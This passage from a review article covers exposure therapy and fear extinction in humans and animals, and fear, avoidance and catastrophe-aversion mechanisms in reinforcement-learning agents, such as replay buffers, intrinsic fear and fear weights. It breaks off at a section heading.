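*Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach* (Nadel, Rogers et al., 2025) compared the two approaches in 1,328 people with OCD and found no significant difference in the number who responded. If the groups were equal in size and about half of each responded, the reported statistic corresponds to a difference of about 4 percentage points. It is unclear from the conference abstract whether patients were randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups of patients could have hidden a difference in how well the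 treatments worked.

The close results are not very surprising, because the treatments overlap. A patient who stays on the bus until her fear falls also learns that she did not faint.

Some cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure works by disproving predictions. *Extinction and beyond* describes treating people with OCD who fear that blasphemous thoughts will send them to Hell. The patients repeat blasphemous statements, imagine damnation, and refrain from praying for forgiveness. The exercise cannot show them what will happen after death, yet the clinicians say they have often treated such patients successfully. They suggest that repetition alone reduces fear of the imagined outcome. This evidence comes from clinical experience, not a trial, and patients might be testing another prediction, such as that the thoughts will be unbearable.

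### Whether safety spreads as far as fear

A therapist can rarely expose a patient to the exact thing that started their fear. A woman bitten by a dog may practise with a friendly labrador, but the treatment is of limited use if she stops fearing only that labrador.

*Spreading the reduction of fear* (Wong, 2025) reviewed 39 conditioning studies in people. When experimenters extinguished fear of the original threat cue, fear of similar stimuli usually fell too. When they extinguished fear of a similar stimulus instead, people generally still feared the original cue and other stimuli like it.

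Harmless meetings with the labrador can leave some fear of the shepherd because the two dogs share only some features. Suppose "dog", "large" and "pointed ears" each account for a third of the woman's fear of the shepherd. The labrador shares the first two. If meeting it reduces the fear attached to both to zero, the shepherd still evokes a third of the original fear, and so does a husky she has never met, because both have pointed ears. If she could instead safely meet the shepherd until her fear was gone, the fear attached to all three features would fall to zero.

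On this reasoning, practising with many different dogs should help, because together they cover more of the shepherd's features. The evidence is mixed. In two studies by Waters and colleagues, people who saw both the original cues and similar ones during extinction were less afraid of new, similar stimuli than people who saw only the originals, but more afraid of the original cues. Zbozinek and Craske used nine stimuli that resembled the threat cue and left out the cue itself. A week later, more fear had returned than after extinction of the original cue. So variety seems to work best when it includes the original threat, which a therapist usually can't supply.

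Even the good results for the original cue may overstate how well extinction spreads to similar stimuli. Five studies found substantial fear of similar stimuli after extinction, and four of them ran the final test on a different day from extinction, whereas many of the more successful studies ran it on the same day. One study also found that extinction spread less in children and adolescents with anxiety disorders than in healthy ones. In another, participants whose safety behaviour was blocked during extinction of the threat cue still used that behaviour for similar stimuli afterwards.

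### Pairing extinction with reward

Extinction normally replaces a bad outcome with nothing. Replacing it with something pleasant might strengthen the new memory formed during extinction. This differs from rewarding people for approaching what they fear, because the pleasant outcome occurs whatever they do.

Keller, Hennings and colleagues (2021), in *Rewarded extinction increases amygdalar connectivity and stabilizes long-term memory traces*, tested this in 25 healthy people. Participants saw pictures of animals and tools, and two thirds of the pictures in each category came with a shock. The shocks then stopped. Participants now saw a pleasant image, such as a peaceful scene, after pictures from one category and nothing after pictures from the other. No animal or tool appeared twice, so participants had to apply what they had learned to new examples. A day later, the rewarded category produced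 less arousal and less expectation of shock than the other.

About a month later, 23 participants returned. Only rewarded extinction had left a stable pattern of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in recalling extinction. This suggests a more durable memory, but it is less direct evidence than a lasting drop in fear. Keller and colleagues also cite rat studies with conflicting results. In one, rewarded extinction reduced the later return of fear, but in another, replacing a shock with a reward prevented relapse less well than omitting the shock.

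In *Utilizing rewards to dampen fear and its recovery*, Brown, Oroz Artigas and colleagues (2025) paired a fear cue with a reward cue. The participants were heterosexual men, and the reward was an erotic picture. After an initial round of extinction, the men saw one fear cue alone, one with a second fear cue, one with the reward cue, and one with a cue that had signalled no reward. None of these led to a shock or a picture. A week later, the experimenters gave the men five unexpected shocks to bring the fear back.

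Among the 24 men whose skin conductance showed they had learned the cues, a fear cue previously shown with a reward cue drew a weaker response than one shown alone. A fear cue shown with a second fear cue also drew a weaker response, as deepened extinction predicts. A second sample of 47 men rated both paired cues as more pleasant than the one shown alone.

A larger prediction error can explain why adding a second fear cue helps, but not why adding a reward cue would, since a reward cue gives no reason to expect a bigger shock. Brown and colleagues had thought the brain's reward system might be responsible, but their scans showed no significant reward-network activity. They suggest that an odd mixture of good and bad cues may be more memorable. The samples were small and all male, and the main comparisons were with a fear cue shown alone, so it is uncertain whether a reward cue works better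 than a neutral one.

### Anxiety as a problem with uncertainty

Much of this work assumes that anxious people expect too much harm. Another proposal is that anxiety is a disorder of learning about uncertainty, and that exposure corrects how people choose between exploring an unfamiliar option and exploiting a familiar one. Two patients might both put the chance of fainting on a bus at 10 percent, one because she has fainted on ten of her last hundred rides and the other because she is guessing. Another ride would teach the first patient almost nothing but the second a great deal, so the second has a reason to take it. Under this proposal, an anxious person treats uncertainty as a reason to stay away, keeps walking to work because walking is familiar, and so remains uncertain about the bus. Exposure makes them explore, and might teach them to explore more in other situations.

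The idea has some appeal because it doesn't assume that anxious people learn about threats in an unusual way. *The effect of social anxiety on threat acquisition and extinction* (Wake, Hedger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 experiments and found no compelling evidence that socially anxious people do. But this result fits many other explanations.

Evidence on uncertainty itself is less encouraging. Questionnaires measure "intolerance of uncertainty", or how badly people cope with not knowing. One study in Wong's review found that this intolerance had no effect on how well extinction spread to similar stimuli, and *Threat expectancies in a VR fear conditioning paradigm follow non-linear extinction patterns* reports that it did not influence people's expectations of threat. These are weak tests, because disliking uncertainty in general is different from misjudging how much you know about a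 particular bus.

The German exposure records can't settle the matter either, because patients rated how likely harm was but not how sure they were. If the proposal is right, patients should choose unfamiliar options more often after treatment, including in situations the treatment did not cover, which a trial could measure directly.

### Keeping real protection

Exposure is sensible only if the therapist has good reason to think the danger is small. Richter and colleagues excluded people with severe heart, kidney or neurological disease, for whom hyperventilating on a bus might be risky. For the bitten woman, a therapist would choose a calm dog on a lead, with its owner present, rather than the shepherd that bit her. Extinction spreads poorly from similar stimuli to the original, which may even be useful here because it could leave her wary of the one dog known to bite.

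The trials can't show how much useful caution patients lose, because their outcome scales measure symptoms, distress and avoidance. If a patient gave up a sensible precaution along with the needless ones, that too would count as improvement.

Patients in the German trial judged that some of what they feared had happened, at least in part. When this occurs, an exercise can make a patient worse, as measured by how likely he thinks the feared event is. Suppose a man gives a talk expecting a 40 percent chance that someone will laugh at him, and someone does. With a learning rate of 0.65, his expectation rises to 40 + 0.65 × (100 − 40) = 79 percent.

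But he may also find that being laughed at is less unpleasant than he had imagined. If he rated it 10 for unpleasantness before and now rates it 3, the expected unpleasantness of his next talk falls from 0.4 × 10 = 4 to 0.79 × 3 ≈ 2.4, even though he now thinks laughter is more likely.

Leer, Haesen and Vervliet (2018), in *Beyond Extinction*, studied this route in the laboratory by continuing to shock some participants after they had learned to fear a cue. They report that prolonged conditioning and repeated exposure to the threat eliminated renewal of the difference in startle between the threat cue and the safe cue, but left expectations intact. They add that in the few earlier studies, repeated exposure to the feared outcome reduced fear more than standard extinction did. A therapist can expose a patient to embarrassment or a brief, harmless discomfort this way, but not to a heart attack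 or a dog bite.

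## Simulated agents that unlearn a behaviour and show it again

When fear returns in a rat or a patient, researchers have to infer that the original memory survived extinction. In a simulated agent, they can inspect the stored experience directly and remove it. Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) did both in *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, and found that their agents showed renewal only if they had a large store of old experience.

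### A robot, a camera and two rooms

The agent is a small virtual robot that steps between fixed positions in a maze. At each position, a panoramic camera gives it a strip of 30 coloured pixels, its only information about where it is. A neural network turns those pixels into a value Q for each possible move. The robot usually makes the move with the highest value, but 30 percent of the time it picks at random. Room A has red light and room B has white light, and the agent has no other cue that the room has changed.

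The update rule is the one for Q given earlier, with the value of the next position added:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + γ × best Q at the next position − old Q)

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

These agents use experience replay, which means they retrain on stored past experience, whereas a simple learner uses each experience only once. At every step, the agent records what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next. The network also trains on a random batch of these records at each new step. When the store is full, the oldest record drops out. Experience replay was inspired by the hippocampus, a brain region in which patterns of activity from earlier experience recur. Walther and colleagues therefore used a small store to imitate damage to the hippocampus. Their intact agents could keep 5,000 records and their memory-impaired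 agents only 150.

If a trial takes ten steps, the small store covers the last 15 trials and the large one the last 500. After 300 trials in room A and 300 in room B, the impaired agent has no records left from room A, while the intact agent still has records of 200 trials there.

### Seeking a reward and avoiding a shock

Walther and colleagues ran two kinds of task, only one of which involved avoidance. In the first, the agent chose between the arms of a T-shaped maze. It earned 1 point for reaching the end of either arm, plus 10 more for the left arm in room A. The bonus stopped in room B and did not resume when the agent returned to room A.

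In the second task, the agent had to reach a goal worth 1 point, and the direct way led through a shock zone where it lost 20 points at each position. It also lost 1 point with every step, so going around the zone lowered its score. The experimenters switched the shocks off in room B and left them off for the return to room A.

The intact agents learned to avoid the shock zone on about 80 percent of trials. At first they kept avoiding it in room B, where they had never received a shock. By the end of extinction they almost always cut through it, but back in room A they began to avoid it again, until they learned that it was harmless there too. The memory-impaired agents learned to avoid the zone in much the same way, but they stopped avoiding it faster in room B and did not start again in room A.

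The T-maze copied an experiment by André and Manahan-Vaughan, in which some rats received a drug that alters learning in the hippocampus. The renewal score below is the ratio of target-arm choices early in the final test to those late in extinction, minus 1.

| Learner | Renewal score |
|---|---|
| Agents with intact memory | 0.59 |
| Agents with impaired memory | −0.14 |
| Untreated rats | 1.08 |
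| Rats given the drug | 0.45 |

With a score of 0.59, for example, an agent that chose the left arm five times in ten at the end of extinction would choose it about eight times in ten on its return. Impairment reduced renewal in both agents and rats, so the model reproduces the direction of the effect. It does not reproduce the size, because the intact agents scored closer to the drugged rats than to the untreated ones.

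The shock maze provides the direct evidence on avoidance. The renewal scores and the network analysis described below come from the reward task. Much of this probably carries over to avoidance, because the agent treats a shock as a negative reward and learns about it in the same way. The one big difference is that an agent that keeps taking the detour learns nothing about the shock zone, whereas one that keeps turning left immediately finds that the bonus has gone.

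The agents in the shock maze learned that the zone was safe because their random moves sometimes took them into it. When Walther and colleagues made random moves rare, the agents kept taking the detour throughout extinction, like the dogs that kept jumping in the shuttle box. These agents showed no renewal because they had never stopped avoiding the zone. Renewal was most reliable when the store held more than 4,000 records and the agent moved at random 25 to 35 percent of the time.

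### How the network comes to tell the rooms apart

After training in room A, the upper layers of the network responded similarly to both rooms, so the agent behaved in room B as it had in room A. During extinction, an intact agent retrained on a mixture of red-lit records, in which the left arm gave a bonus, and white-lit records, in which it did not. The network could predict both correctly only by using the colour, and by the end of extinction its upper layers responded very differently to the two rooms. The impaired agent soon had only white-lit records, so new learning overwrote the old and the network never distinguished the rooms.

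This account is simpler than the latent-cause theory, in which an animal infers that a new hidden situation has begun. Here the separation is a by-product of fitting old and new experience together, and the agent makes no such inference. The account also agrees with what Peschken and colleagues concluded from their pigeons, that animals learn which features of their surroundings matter. But those pigeons were working for food, so the results from them are also indirect evidence about avoidance.

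A follow-up from the same university, *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (2025), examined the individual units of a similar network. The agent again sought a reward in a T-maze, with 200 trials in each phase. Many units came to respond mainly when the agent was in one part of the maze, much as "place cells" do in a rat's hippocampus. Most of this map changed when the light switched from white to blue, and only about 6 percent of the units that behaved like place cells did so under both lights. When the white light returned, the original map and the preference for the left arm returned too.

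The follow-up included two controls. Agents that went through all three phases under the same light showed no renewal. Neither did agents that trained only on records from their last five trials, although they learned the original task.

The title presents the change of map as the mechanism of renewal, which goes a little further than the results. Without replay, the map changed when the lights differed most, but the behaviour did not return. With replay and only a slight difference in light, the behaviour returned even though the two maps were hard to tell apart. The paper attributes this second mismatch to an imperfect measure of map similarity. That may be right, but it does not explain the first mismatch. A new map may be necessary for renewal but not sufficient.

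### Old records of danger

Old records do little harm when a network can link them to a red light. But if the danger ends in the same room where it began, the old records contradict the new ones. Suppose an agent has 100 records of shocks at one spot when the shocks stop. The agent loses 6 points in extra steps by going around the spot and 20 points from a shock, so crossing is worthwhile once its estimated chance of a shock falls below 30 percent. If the network learns the average of all stored records, reaching that point takes 234 harmless crossings. A learner with no stored records and a learning rate of 0.5 would need only two, which would lower its expected loss from crossing from 20 points to 5, less than the 6 it loses by going around.

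The slower learner is better off if the danger is real but irregular. If half of all crossings bring a shock, a quarter of the learners without a store will avoid a shock twice in a row and conclude that the spot is safe. In a learner with a hundred stored records, two crossings without a shock hardly change the average. The store therefore helps a learner remember real danger, but it also makes needless caution slower to unlearn.

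Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, call a version of this problem the interference-forgetting dilemma. A large store keeps outdated records, while a small one loses accurate records of places the agent has not visited lately. In their test, one goal drops from 4 points to 1 while another stays at 2, and the agent sees only the area around the first. To choose well elsewhere, it has to learn that the first goal is now worse and remember the value of the second. They delete old records only from the neighbourhood of each new one, which substantially improved adaptation in agents that plan with a learned model of their environment.

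Under local deletion, an agent that avoids a place produces no new records there, so records of the old shocks stay in the store indefinitely. This is good only if the place is still dangerous. An ordinary store instead drops those records once they are old enough, so the agent may lose its caution without checking whether the place is safe.

*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) describes a simulated walking robot that had to adapt when friction changed without warning. Shortening the robot's memory of past experiences helped in some conditions but did not restore lasting adaptation. Another option is to keep the stored experiences and change which ones the agent replays. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that accounting for how the environment has changed improved performance by 11.54 percent over earlier replay methods.

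Rats seem to replay danger too. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* describes an experiment in which rats ran on a track that was half light and half dark, and received two mild shocks when they entered a shock zone. Afterwards they tended to stay in the light half, and when they reached the boundary with the dark half, their brain activity represented the path ahead to the shock zone. This activity could help keep them away, or it could merely accompany the decision to stay.

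### Treating AI failures as disorders

The memory-impaired agents did not resume their detour in room A, where the shocks had originally happened. This did no harm because the experimenters had left the shocks off, but with the shocks back on, these agents would have walked into them. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018), in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, had similarly warned that removing harmful experiences from an AI system's memory could lead to worse behaviour than the original problem.

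More broadly, they proposed modelling harmful behaviour in AI systems as psychological disorders, which engineers would diagnose and treat. They suggested two kinds of treatment. One resembles behavioural therapy and retrains the system in controlled settings, so that new experiences offset the harmful ones. The other resembles medication and alters the reward signal from outside. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

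*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) tested a treatment that combines the two. Some agents in a simple grid world lost points whenever a threat was in view, and others received a shock on the short route to their goal. Both groups learned to take another route. After Prasad removed the penalty or the shock and continued training, the agents chose the feared route only 20 percent of the time. A reward for reaching that route did not help, because the agents never went there to collect it.

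Penalizing the safe route worked much better. The penalty faded to zero during training, and afterwards the agents chose the feared route 90 to 93 percent of the time. The penalty is a fairly close counterpart of response prevention because it acts on the avoidance itself.

Prasad's agents used a training method that discards experience soon after learning from it, so a lack of new experience was enough to sustain their avoidance, without a store of old shocks. But the 20 percent figure comes from only five runs for each kind of avoidance. It is also unclear whether the treatment removed any useful caution. In one task, the feared route ran alongside lava that could kill the agent, and treated agents chose it more often than agents that had never had the penalty (93 percent against 73). This may have been an improvement, since that route led to a goal worth more, but it doesn't show how careful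 the agents were near the lava.

### When a likeness is more than resemblance

Prasad calls these results computational analogies, not clinical equivalents. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) gives three criteria that a study would need to meet before claiming more.

A machine meets the cause criterion if its history changed it. The best evidence is a comparison with an identical copy that did not have that history. The study must also show a change in what the machine can do or tends to do, not just in its questionnaire score, and record whether the change lasts.

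Under the alternatives criterion, only a process shared with people should explain the change. A language model that gives anxious answers after being given a passage about an ambush may only be continuing the text in a likely way, because it has learned from many descriptions of frightened people. This explanation doesn't apply to an agent that learned purely by trial and error, because it wasn't trained on text. Other explanations do apply, such as general damage to the network or side effects of the training procedure, including the replay of experience from earlier training.

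The correspondence criterion requires the result to fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this with learned helplessness, in which animals exposed to inescapable shocks later fail to escape escapable ones. On one theory, the animals learn that their actions make no difference. On another, passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and having control suppresses it. For decades both theories predicted the same behaviour. Then Amat and colleagues silenced part of rats' prefrontal cortex while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. Because these rats had control, they should have escaped later shocks normally on the first theory. A day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the second theory predicts.

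Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 published studies. The table shows how many received each rating, with the number from the seven studies of trial-and-error agents in brackets.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 (5) | 25 (2) | 7 (0) | – |
| Alternatives | 0 (0) | 15 (2) | 14 (4) | 13 (0) |
| Correspondence | 0 (0) | 8 (3) | 35 (4) | – |

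One trial-and-error study had no alternative explanations to exclude, so it is missing from the middle row. The seven studies did well at establishing cause, partly because researchers can easily copy such agents and give each copy a different history. In five, the change came from the consequences of the agent's own actions, as in an animal experiment. In the other two, the experimenters altered the network directly.

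These counts are a rough guide. Four of the seven came from a separate, targeted search, and the audit doesn't cover the machine-learning literature completely. Two language models rated the studies, and no human coder checked their ratings. The models agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43 studies but agreed less on the alternatives criterion.

By these standards, the renewed avoidance in Walther's agents partly meets the cause criterion. The agents changed their route, and the experiment recorded how long the change lasted. But the memory-impaired agents are the wrong comparison, because they had the same history and a different learning procedure. Comparing the two groups shows that the memory store matters, but it can't show which part of the history matters. The follow-up's agents that stayed under one light are a better control, but only for reward seeking.

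How the alternatives criterion applies depends on what the agents are meant to model. If the claim is that they have something like fear, the store of old records is enough to explain their behaviour without it. If the claim is that replay produces renewal in animals, the store represents the process under study rather than a competing explanation. General damage is unlikely to explain the missing renewal, since the impaired agents learned the original tasks normally.

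Correspondence is the hardest to establish, and a good fit to behaviour would not be enough. In *Human cerebellum and ventral tegmental area interact during extinction of learned fear* (2026), Nio, Pais Pereira and colleagues fitted a deep reinforcement learning model to the averaged skin responses of 43 people and used it to estimate the prediction error on each trial. This shows that such models can describe human fear, but rival models might describe it equally well. The participants also could not avoid the shock.

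Walther and colleagues make a prediction that could distinguish their theory from a rival. They propose that the hippocampus matters because it replays old experience during extinction, so damage before extinction should weaken renewal and damage afterwards should make little difference. If the hippocampus instead retrieves information about which room the animal is in, damage after extinction should weaken renewal too. Animal studies conflict about the effects of damage both before and after extinction, and several found less renewal after later damage, which favours the rival theory. Walther and colleagues suggest that damage within a day of extinction may have interrupted replay that was still stabilizing the memories. If so, damage long after extinction should leave renewal intact.

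## Agents with a separate fear signal

An agent that forgets a danger while it is still there will walk back into it, as the memory-impaired agents in the shock maze would have done if the shocks had returned. To prevent this, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues gave agents a separate fear signal in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first version released in 2016). This "fear" is only a number that the program subtracts during learning.

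Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn from stored experience much as Walther's agents did. Once a DQN learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops producing records of it. The old records drop out of the store, the network keeps changing, and nothing in the training data keeps the estimated value of the fatal action low. Eventually the agent takes that action again, suffers the catastrophe and relearns to avoid it. A larger penalty does not help, because the record of the penalty disappears too. Keeping every record only slows the forgetting, since catastrophes become a tiny share of the training data.

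A DQN may stop avoiding a danger that is still present, whereas the dogs in the shuttle box kept avoiding one that was gone.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and steps left or right each turn, with some random slippage. The player earns between 0 and 1 point per turn, depending on height, but stepping off either end is fatal. A DQN soon learns to turn back before the edge, but with more training it starts walking right every turn and dies repeatedly.

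### Turning a catastrophe into a penalty

The remedy requires someone to specify which events count as catastrophes, but not how to avoid them. When one happens, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states it copies is the fear radius. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers and learns to estimate the probability that a catastrophe will follow within the fear radius. The program then subtracts that estimate from the target that the main network learns:

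target = reward + best Q at the next state − fear factor × estimated danger of the next state

The fear factor is multiplied by the estimated danger to give the penalty. On the hill it was 40, so an estimated danger of 0.8 subtracts 32 points, while a turn earns at most 1. The danger buffer never discards anything, but it stays small because catastrophes are rare.

With a fear radius of 5, every agent with the fear signal stopped dying in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. The results were more mixed in three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The agents with fear outscored the standard agents in all three. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the standard agent scored nothing in the time allowed, while the agent with fear learned to cross. The agents with fear also lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as the standard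 agents, perhaps because trading lives for points was worthwhile.

Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, but this did no better than the standard method. Remembering the fatal step does not seem to be enough, because the agent also needs a warning while it can still turn back.

### How much reward fear can take away

Any such penalty might make an agent too cautious, and Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best possible policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone. The agent with fear then loses, on average, no more than this per step:

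fear factor × ε

If the best policy is in the danger zone 2 percent of the time, an agent with a fear factor of 0.5 can lose at most 0.01. With the factor of 40 used on the hill, it can lose up to 0.8, which is most of the available reward. At that factor, the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing if the best policy is in the danger zone more than 2.5 percent of the time. That is probably the case on the hill, because the best place to stand is fairly near the edge.

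A second proof shows that when the fear model makes mistakes, the expected loss shrinks as the model gets more examples. This is only partly reassuring about overcaution, because the proof measures the model's errors at the states that the agent with fear visits, and a false alarm matters most at states that the agent then avoids.

### A danger zone that is too wide

A made-up corridor of 20 squares, with a cliff after the last one, shows the effect of the fear radius. Each turn the agent must step left or right, and it earns its square's number divided by 20. Only a step right from square 20 is dangerous, so the best policy is to shuttle between squares 19 and 20, which earns an average of 0.975 per turn. In this example, the fear model outputs 1 on every square from which the agent could reach the cliff within the fear radius, and 0 elsewhere.

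| Fear radius | Penalized squares | Most it can earn outside them | Earnings with a fear factor of 1 | Earnings with a fear factor of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16–20 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 11–20 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.975 |

With a fear factor of 1, doubling the radius lowers the agent's earnings by another 0.25 per turn and prevents no additional falls. In the last cell of the table, shuttling at the edge is worth 0.975 − 0.4 = 0.575 after the penalty, more than the 0.475 available outside the zone, so the agent goes in. Once inside, it has no reason to keep away from the cliff, because every square there carries the same penalty. A zone that is too wide can therefore make the agent less careful near the cliff, as well as needlessly cautious farther away.

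Training the fear model on equal numbers of examples from the safe and danger buffers can also exaggerate danger. Suppose the safe buffer holds 10,000 records and the danger buffer holds 100, and one square appears 100 times in the first and 10 times in the second. A catastrophe followed 10 of the 110 visits to that square, or 9 percent. But the square makes up 1 percent of the safe examples and 10 percent of the dangerous ones, so with equal sampling the model learns a danger of 10/11, or 91 percent.

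A radius that is too short also fails. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a radius of 5 survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to recover. In the better runs, it often gave intermediate values, between 0.1 and 0.5, which signaled that the danger was growing. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20. A wider gradient can therefore be useful, provided that fear rises gradually as the agent approaches failure.

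### A planner that remembers poison

A memory of danger that lasts too well causes the opposite failure. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, illustrates it with a route planner on a ten-by-ten grid. The planner can see the whole map, including all the food, but not which food is poisonous. When the agent eats poison or finds little to eat, it leaves a bad memory on the map, and later plans add a charge for crossing the cells that carry it:

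cost = moves + weather + uncertainty + slope + remembered harm

The middle three terms were zero in the two examples that Howard shows.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on the chosen path | 12 | 5 |
| Charge for remembered harm | 8.15 | 2.76 |
| Total cost of the chosen path | 20.15 | 7.76 |
| Moves on the shorter path | 10 | 4 |

The "long detours" mentioned in the abstract add only two moves in the first example and one in the second, where the agent also goes to a different food cell.

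The program's log scores the shorter paths by length alone, so it does not show the totals that the planner compared. It does list the remembered harm along each path, which in the first example is 5.04 units on the chosen path and 5.82 on the shorter one. The penalty on the chosen path works out to 1.62 points per unit. At that rate, the shorter path's total would have been 19.4, slightly less than the chosen path's. Either the rate differs between cells or something else decided the choice. The second example makes more sense, since the same calculation gives a total of 8.04 for the shorter path and 7.76 for the chosen one.

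The program removes food that the agent has eaten and puts new food at a random location, so the memory often marks a place that is no longer harmful. Seeing the whole map does not correct this, because the planner adds the penalty whatever the map shows. A two-move detour would be a sensible precaution if poison tended to return to the same spot.

The design largely guarantees the result. Howard placed obstacles to force long journeys, gave poison severe effects, and put remembered harm directly into the cost the planner minimizes. Howard calls the set-up "too predictable" to produce all the other failures the paper lists, such as dithering between equally good routes. Two snapshots also can't show how common the detours are. Howard suggests limiting how much longer a detour may be than the lowest-risk path, but does not test this.

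### Letting surprise set the weight of fear

Once at full strength, the fear factor in Lipton's agents stayed constant. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, let the influence of fear rise and fall. Their agent has two learners. The ordinary one estimates the value of each action, counting rewards and punishments together. The fear learner ignores rewards and estimates only how much punishment to expect in each state. The more it expects, the harder it pushes the agent toward certain withdrawal moves. In simplified form:

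pull toward a withdrawal move = (1 − ω) × ordinary value + ω × expected punishment

Other moves get only the first term. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much fear counts.

In the flexible version, the program sets the weight on fear by taking a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, multiplying it by a constant and capping the result at 1. Fear therefore counts for more while outcomes are surprising and for less once the agent can predict them. Even a severe punishment stops raising the weight once the agent predicts it perfectly. The agent can still avoid that punishment, because the ordinary learner counts punishments too.

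In the main simulation, the agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite corner, where it earns 1 point. Each painful cell it enters takes away 0.1 points, and one move in ten slips sideways. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged ten runs. They compared the flexible weight with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

Raising the fixed weight from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced total pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures because it lost track of the goal, and each episode continued until it got there. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent at 0.5, the safest fixed weight, and needed far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 and did not fall further because random slips kept producing errors.

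The comparison leaves out a fixed weight of 0.42, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from changing the weight and how much from ending up at a good value. Mahajan and colleagues also tuned the flexible weight's settings separately for each environment, and they claim only that some setting works well in each. But when they moved the goal to another corner halfway through training, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 adapted poorly.

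### Rewards hidden behind pain

In a T-shaped maze, the larger reward lay to the right, beyond a patch of painful cells, and a smaller one lay to the left. The right side was only marginally better after accounting for pain and delay, and an agent without the fear learner chose the two sides about equally often. As the fixed weight rose, agents went right less, so less information about the larger reward reached the cells leading to it. At high weights, the agents gave the path to that reward little value. This is the hot stove effect again, with fear biasing the sample. These agents lost little because the two sides were so close in value, but they would also have missed a much larger reward if they had stopped going right before finding it.

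A third task offered three routes with different amounts of pain. Increasing the weight on fear reduced pain up to a weight of 0.7. Above that, agents tried to stay in painless cells while searching for the goal, and could take more steps and experience more pain, because every extra step was another chance to slip into a painful cell.

A reviewer of the paper objected that an ordinary learner might behave in the same way if it simply counted each punishment more heavily. A one-step choice shows that this is plausible. Suppose a reward R comes with a shock of size p, and withdrawing earns nothing. By the formula above, the agent approaches if (1 − ω)(R − p) is greater than ωp, which simplifies to:

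R > p / (1 − ω)

An ordinary learner that multiplies every shock by 1 / (1 − ω) makes exactly the same choice. A weight of 0.1 multiplies shocks by about 1.1, a weight of 0.5 doubles them, and a weight of 0.9 makes them ten times as bad. In the main grid, a weight of 0.9 raises the pain of one cell to 1 point, the full value of the goal, which may be why the agent with that weight did so badly.

Mahajan and colleagues concede that their results do not show that a separate fear learner is necessary. They argue that such a learner keeps a memory of punishment that later rewards cannot erase, and that it matches what researchers know about the brain. The same reviewer pointed out that the agent is not strictly safe, because a large enough reward will still lead it to make a fatal choice. This follows from the formula, because for any weight below 1, some R exceeds the threshold.

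Another reviewer noted that the agent needs to know which moves count as withdrawal. Mahajan and colleagues trained these moves beforehand in the same grid, using only punishments, and they regard this training as a stand-in for evolution. A robot would also need to acquire this knowledge, and the pain totals don't include any harm involved in doing so.

### Jellyfish in virtual reality

To look for a flexible weight in people, Mahajan and colleagues showed 28 healthy volunteers virtual jellyfish in four colours. On each of 240 trials, the participant either touched the jellyfish or pulled back, and then received a painful shock or nothing. It was better to touch one colour and avoid another. For these two colours, the right action led to a shock 20 percent of the time and the wrong one 80 percent. For the other two, the chance of a shock in the first half was 50 percent whichever action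 the participant chose. In the second half, it became better to touch one of them and avoid the other.

If fear counts for more when outcomes are unpredictable, people should withdraw too often early on and less so later. Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with an expected 120 for random choices and 66 for someone who knew the rules from the start. They clearly learned, but simple measures of their choices and reaction times did not show the predicted pattern. For example, the fall in excess withdrawal between the second and fourth quarters was not significant (p = 0.76).

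The support comes from comparing models fitted to every trial. Lower scores in the table mean better predictions.

| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| Adding a constant preference for touching or pulling back | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| Adding a fixed fear weight as well | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| Making the fear weight flexible | 7,864 | 12,206 |

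The constant preference, which for most people was for touching, gave the biggest improvement. A fixed fear weight added little, but letting the weight vary helped much more, by 84 points for choices alone and 91 for choices and reaction times together.

This is reasonable evidence that something about withdrawal changed during the session, but weaker evidence that uncertainty caused the change. Outcomes became more predictable for everyone as the session went on, so an urge to withdraw that faded with practice might fit the results just as well. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would include cues that become less predictable.

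They suggest that people with anxiety or chronic pain may fail to reduce their fear once a situation becomes predictable. Treatment would then help patients distinguish what they can control from what they can't, instead of trying to reduce fear in general.

### No visits, no errors

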